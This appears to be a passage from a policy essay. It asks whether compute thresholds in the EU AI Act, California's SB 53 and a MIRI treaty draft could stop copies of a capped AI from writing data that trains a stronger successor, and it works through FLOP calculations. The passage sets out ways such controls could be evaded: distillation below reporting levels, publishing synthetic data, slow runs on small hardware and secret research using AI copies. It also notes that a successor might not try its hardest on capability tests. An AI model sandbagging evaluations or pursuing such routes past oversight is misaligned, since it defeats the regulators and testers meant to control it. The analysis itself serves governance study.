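A complete ban would also have a drawback for safety, because it would stop copies from writing training data to fix a successor's behaviour.

### Counting the copies' computation

Regulators can also look at how much computation a developer uses for training, regardless of the data. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act doesn't forbid training above this threshold.

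A collective makes the counting harder, because the copies may use more computation to write the data than the successor uses to learn from it. The European Commission gives an approximate formula for the training computation *C* of some common language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Writing a token takes about 2 × *P* operations, a third as many as training on one, because it doesn't require computing changes to the model's weights.

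Suppose the copies and the successor each have 100 billion parameters. The successor starts from random weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which come from the copies. The copies wrote 64 attempts for every one the developer kept, so they produced 64 trillion tokens in all. At 100 tokens a second each, 100,000 copies would take about 74 days to write that many.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
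|---|---|---|
| Training the successor | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 0.60 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing all the attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 6.4 × 10¹³ | 1.28 × 10²⁵ |
| Both | | 1.88 × 10²⁵ |

The copies used more than twice as much computation as the successor's own training run. If regulators count only that run, the successor reaches 60% of the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Counting the copies' computation as well brings it to 188%.

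Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains a model on the best 10 has to include the computation for generating all 100 in the model's training total. If a developer retrains the copies' own weights instead of starting from random ones, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the old.

A collective could fall under several exceptions. Developers need not count the computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. In the example, publishing the copies' texts would bring the successor back down to 60% of the threshold, although it would be no less capable and anyone else could now train on the same texts. Developers also need not count the original training of the models they distill. They can leave out research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such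 as experiments that lead to a more efficient training technique. It is unclear from the guidelines whether this exception still applies when copies learn the lessons. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, which might include research done by the copies. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

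California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If the example used ten times as many tokens at each step, its total would be 6 × 10²⁵ without the copies' writing, which is under the threshold, and 1.9 × 10²⁶ with it, which is well over.

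The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The regulatory threshold may be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that it dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

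### Banning large training runs

The MIRI draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model and 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing one. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in person. The successor in the example would be illegal even if the compute used for the copies' writing weren't counted, as would new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty organisation could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo many benefits. They also say that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

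These limits would stop most attempts to train a large successor from random weights, but distilling a group's work into an existing model takes much less computation. Even at peak processor speed, Luo and colleagues' 20-hour run would have used 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 6% of the amount that developers would have to report. Training a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens of the copies' best work would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, also below the reporting level. If the 16 million exchanges with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens each, training a 100-billion-parameter model on all of them would take just under 10²² FLOP.

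The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so it seems to leave out text that copies write beforehand. A broader clause commits countries not to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which might cover a small but effective distillation run. Inspectors would still need a way to find out about it.

The limit on unmonitored hardware does less to prevent retraining than to prevent the training of new models. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP, five months to reach 10²³ and four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardware limit would make illegally large runs too slow to be feasible. Their argument is convincing for new models, but a determined developer could wait five months to exceed the limit on retraining.

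Better algorithms would weaken all these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. If capped AI researchers doubled the pace, to ninefold a year, the same drop would take about two years.

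The draft therefore restricts research too. Its inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Capped copies that can do AI research would undermine this plan. A secret project that used them would need fewer people, so fewer could report it, and inspectors might not know the copies existed.

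Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that can automate much of AI development. They write that if one already exists, governments have to control inference as well as training. A treaty that allowed human-level copies capable of research would therefore need the invasive controls on inference that the MIRI draft is meant to avoid.

### Testing the successor before anyone uses it

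A limit on computation is only a substitute for a limit on ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testers can instead examine the finished successor, whether it came from distillation or from new research. But by then the successor exists, so even if it fails the test, somebody could steal its weights or the developer could use it anyway.

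The test has to come before internal use as well as release, because a successor can help build the next model without ever reaching a customer. California's law partly covers this. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes how they review risks before they release a model or use it extensively themselves. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so it might not cover a successor that never left the laboratory.

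SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and some provisions follow in 2027, according to the National Law Review. Brookings, a research institute, says the law relies on transparency and disclosure rather than control or limits on capability. A developer could therefore find that a successor model was far above human level, report the risks truthfully, follow its own framework and keep using it.

A stricter law could forbid the use of any successor that fails the test, but a pass would still be weak evidence that the successor can't do a forbidden task. If it doesn't complete the task in any of 300 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under that, a thousand copies making one attempt each would still succeed nearly ten times on average. The 1% bound also assumes that the successor was trying to complete the task.

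Testing one copy of the successor repeats the original mistake, because whether the cap lasts depends on what copies can do together. Testers would have to let many copies of the successor work together, train a student on their joint output and test that student as well. If the student scored above the cap, the testers would know the cap couldn't last, but they would also have built the kind of system it was supposed to prevent. They could reduce the danger by using smaller models and a narrow subject, but would then have to guess whether the result holds at full size.
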